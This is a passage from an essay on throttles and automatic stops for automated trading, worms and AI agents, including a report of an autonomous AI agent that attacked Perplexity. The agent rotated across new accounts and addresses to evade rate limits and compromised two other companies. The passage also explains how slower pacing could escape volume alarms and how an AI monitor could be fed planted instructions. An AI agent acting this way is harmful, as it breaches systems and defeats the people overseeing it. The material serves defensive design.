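An internal system began emailing Knight's staff at 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9:30 and the losses began. It sent 97 emails that named the router and described the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

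When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff through a serious incident.

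Better alarms might have prevented the whole loss, since staff had an hour and a half to act on the emails. Once trading began, even stopping the router after five minutes would have cost about $50 million, assuming the losses built up evenly at about $10 million a minute.

A limit on the router would have helped at that speed, even if nobody had noticed the problem. If Knight had allowed at most 1,000 trades per customer order, the 212 orders could have produced no more than 212,000 trades, about 5% of the actual number. The old counter would have helped even more if it had worked, because it stopped each order at the number of shares the customer wanted.

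One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits, but the router had nothing similar. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

### Leaving the restart to a person

Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to count how many times an automated trading strategy has repeated. After a number of repetitions fixed in advance, the trading system must shut off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

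Only a person can restore the allowance, so the throttle caps the total number of repetitions. If the firm sets the cap at K and each repetition can do at most h of damage, the damage before the stop is at most h × K, however slowly the staff respond.

When an AI agent has a stop of this kind, a late response delays its work instead of letting it do more damage. Suppose a cleanup agent under the token bucket also has to stop after 100 deletions until someone restarts it. If it goes wrong on Friday evening, it reaches 100 in four hours and stops. By Monday it has deleted 100 workloads instead of as many as 1,220. If the deletions were legitimate, the company has lost two days of cleanup.

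The regulation also deals with a problem from the previous section, where three transfers passed a spending limit because none had finished when the gateway checked the others. It requires a firm to count every order against its limits as soon as it sends the order. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders.

The European Commission expects trading firms to supplement their limits with real-time alerts that identify disorderly trading or a breach of the limits. A firm without these alerts might learn of a fault only when its trading system switched off.

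### The virus throttle

The EU's throttle counts the actions a system has already taken, but researchers at Hewlett-Packard had earlier built one that counts the actions a program is still waiting to take. They were trying to contain worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. The Code-Red worm had infected hundreds of thousands of machines in 2001 (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, *Internet Quarantine*, 2003).

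Williamson pointed out in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that computer viruses spread far faster than people can respond. An infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly reconnects to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson therefore proposed limiting only connections to new machines.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working version. The throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines and lets connections to them through at once. Any other connection joins a queue, and the throttle releases one a second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections. In normal use the queue rarely held more than a handful of connections, so the user of an uninfected computer would hardly notice a delay.

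If a worm attempts v new connections a second, the queue grows by v − 1 a second, because one leaves. The time until the throttle stops the worm is therefore about:

100/(v − 1) seconds

For a worm that attempts 20 connections a second, this gives 5.3 seconds before the throttle stops it. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.44 seconds, during which the worm made five connections. They also tested a real worm, Nimda, which attempted connections much faster. The throttle stopped it in a quarter of a second, after one connection.

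A slower worm runs longer before the throttle stops it. At two attempts a second, it takes 100 seconds to fill the queue. At one a second, the queue never grows, so the worm can contact 86,400 new machines a day without triggering the stop and would have to be detected some other way.

A gateway could treat an agent's emails the same way, queueing those above the limit instead of refusing them. If a hijacked agent tried to send a false price to 10,000 customers, 20 emails would go out, 100 would join the queue, and the gateway would then stop the agent. Staff could read the queued emails before deciding whether to release them. If the agent sent a harmless burst of 30 invoices at the end of the month, the last ten would arrive up to half an hour late.

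Twycross and Williamson also examined how many computers need the throttle, which stops an infected computer from spreading a worm but doesn't protect it from infection. On a test network of 16 machines without throttles, the Nimda worm infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines barely changed that time. With three quarters throttled, the worm reached only about half the machines in the same time and still hadn't infected all 16 after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, the worm couldn't spread.

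Later analysis of worms on the whole internet also found limited benefit from throttling only some machines. If a throttled machine passes on nothing, and a share f of machines are throttled, the worm initially spreads at 1 − f times its normal rate. Throttling half the machines makes the worm take twice as long to spread, and even throttling 90% makes it take only ten times as long. Limits on the main routers work much better, because each router carries the traffic of many machines.

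Partial coverage would probably also give a company with 20 agents less protection than it expects. If 19 go through a gateway and one doesn't, that one can still write to every customer within minutes.

### 48,000 requests in 13 minutes

Perplexity, the AI search company, says it held off an autonomous AI agent for two weeks in October and November 2026. The agent was looking for cloud credentials that would let its operator use advanced AI models through Amazon. The operator began by probing at low volume from a few disposable accounts, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026). On 2 November the agent sped up and sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of 62 a second.

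Perplexity's rate limits did little to hold the agent back. NDTV Profit's *13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests* (2026) reports that when the agent reached a limit, it switched to a newly created account. It used more than 40 accounts and about 290 internet addresses.

Perplexity Computer, the company's own agent platform, detected the attack while monitoring the application's logs and alerted the security team. It had noticed many new accounts putting suspicious addresses into features that open outside links, according to Infobae's *Un agente de vigilancia de Perplexity bloquea el ataque de una IA* (2026). Each account revealed only part of the attack, so the system grouped them by shared internet addresses, email domains and servers (Infobae, *Un programa de IA atacó a Perplexity durante dos semanas*, 2026).

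Infobae's first article also credits Computer with blocking the attack. Perplexity's statement, which Help Net Security quotes, credits two ordinary controls. One checked the addresses that Perplexity's servers were asked to open, and the other checked whether each account had permission for what it requested. Many of the 48,000 requests needed no blocking because the agent was guessing at about 28,000 possible routes into the system, and those that didn't exist returned a "not found" error.

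The two controls would have refused the same requests even if the security team had been asleep or the agent had spread the requests over a year. The alert helped the team add further blocks and trace the attack to a server that the operator had left exposed. Files there showed that the agent was also inside the systems of two other companies, and Perplexity warned both on 4 November, while the intrusions were still under way.

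A slower campaign might not have set off the same alarm. The probing began between 24 and 28 October, five to nine days before the alert, which came on the day the agent sped up. Perplexity hasn't said whether Computer would have caught the slower probing. At one request a minute, the agent would have needed 33 days to send 48,000 requests, and each of 40 accounts would have sent one every 40 minutes. An alarm based on volume would probably miss this, though the shared email domains and suspicious addresses could still expose the accounts.

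Other parts of the same operation moved slowly. The agent looked for secret files in Perplexity's cloud storage 3,681 times in 14 hours, or about four times a minute, and found none. At one of the other two companies, it installed a program that collected passwords and contacted the attacker about 1,000 times in 15 hours, or roughly once every 54 seconds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also averaged fewer than three actions a minute.

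This is Perplexity's account of its own defences, and Perplexity sells the product it credits with the detection. The company also cautions that the files on the attacker's server were incomplete and that the agent's notes may overstate what the agent achieved elsewhere.

### Whether people can keep up

A person can stop an agent in time only if the alerts are few enough to read. If a careful reviewer needs two minutes to check an email, they can check 30 an hour, which is enough for one agent limited to 20 an hour. Fifty such agents could send 1,000 emails an hour, and checking them all would take 34 reviewers. If a tripwire flagged only the most unusual 2%, one reviewer could check every flagged email but would never see a harmful one that looked normal.

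Reviewers also become less careful. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission requests and showed signs of approval fatigue within weeks. It responded partly by confining the agent to a sandbox, where it can work freely without reaching much outside. This reduced the number of requests by 84%, which should leave people more attention for each one, although Anthropic doesn't report whether they judged the remaining requests any better.

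Experienced users let the agent proceed without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it is running. Watching for problems instead of approving each step may be a better use of their time. But Anthropic warns that this depends on users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course, which becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

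The same fatigue could weaken an automatic stop that requires a person to restart the agent. Suppose an agent must stop after every 20 actions, and a tired reviewer restarts it 93% of the time without noticing that anything is wrong. The reviewer would refuse about one request in 14, so the agent would take about 286 actions on average before the first refusal. The real restart rate for harmful requests may be much lower than 93%. Still, if a stop interrupts ordinary work several times a day, people will learn to restart the agent out of habit. A company would do better to set the limit high enough that the agent rarely reaches it, provided the company can tolerate the damage that so many actions could do.

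Software can monitor the logs when people can't, as Perplexity Computer did. But an AI monitor reads text that an attacker may have written, including addresses and messages in the logs, so the attacker can try to plant instructions for it too. Anthropic faced a similar risk after a security exercise in February 2026. Staff were discussing a malicious prompt on the company's internal Slack when someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack.

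A company can reduce this risk by letting the monitor stop an agent but not restart one or raise its limit. An attacker who fooled the monitor could then keep it from intervening or make it halt legitimate work, but the agent's original limit would still apply.
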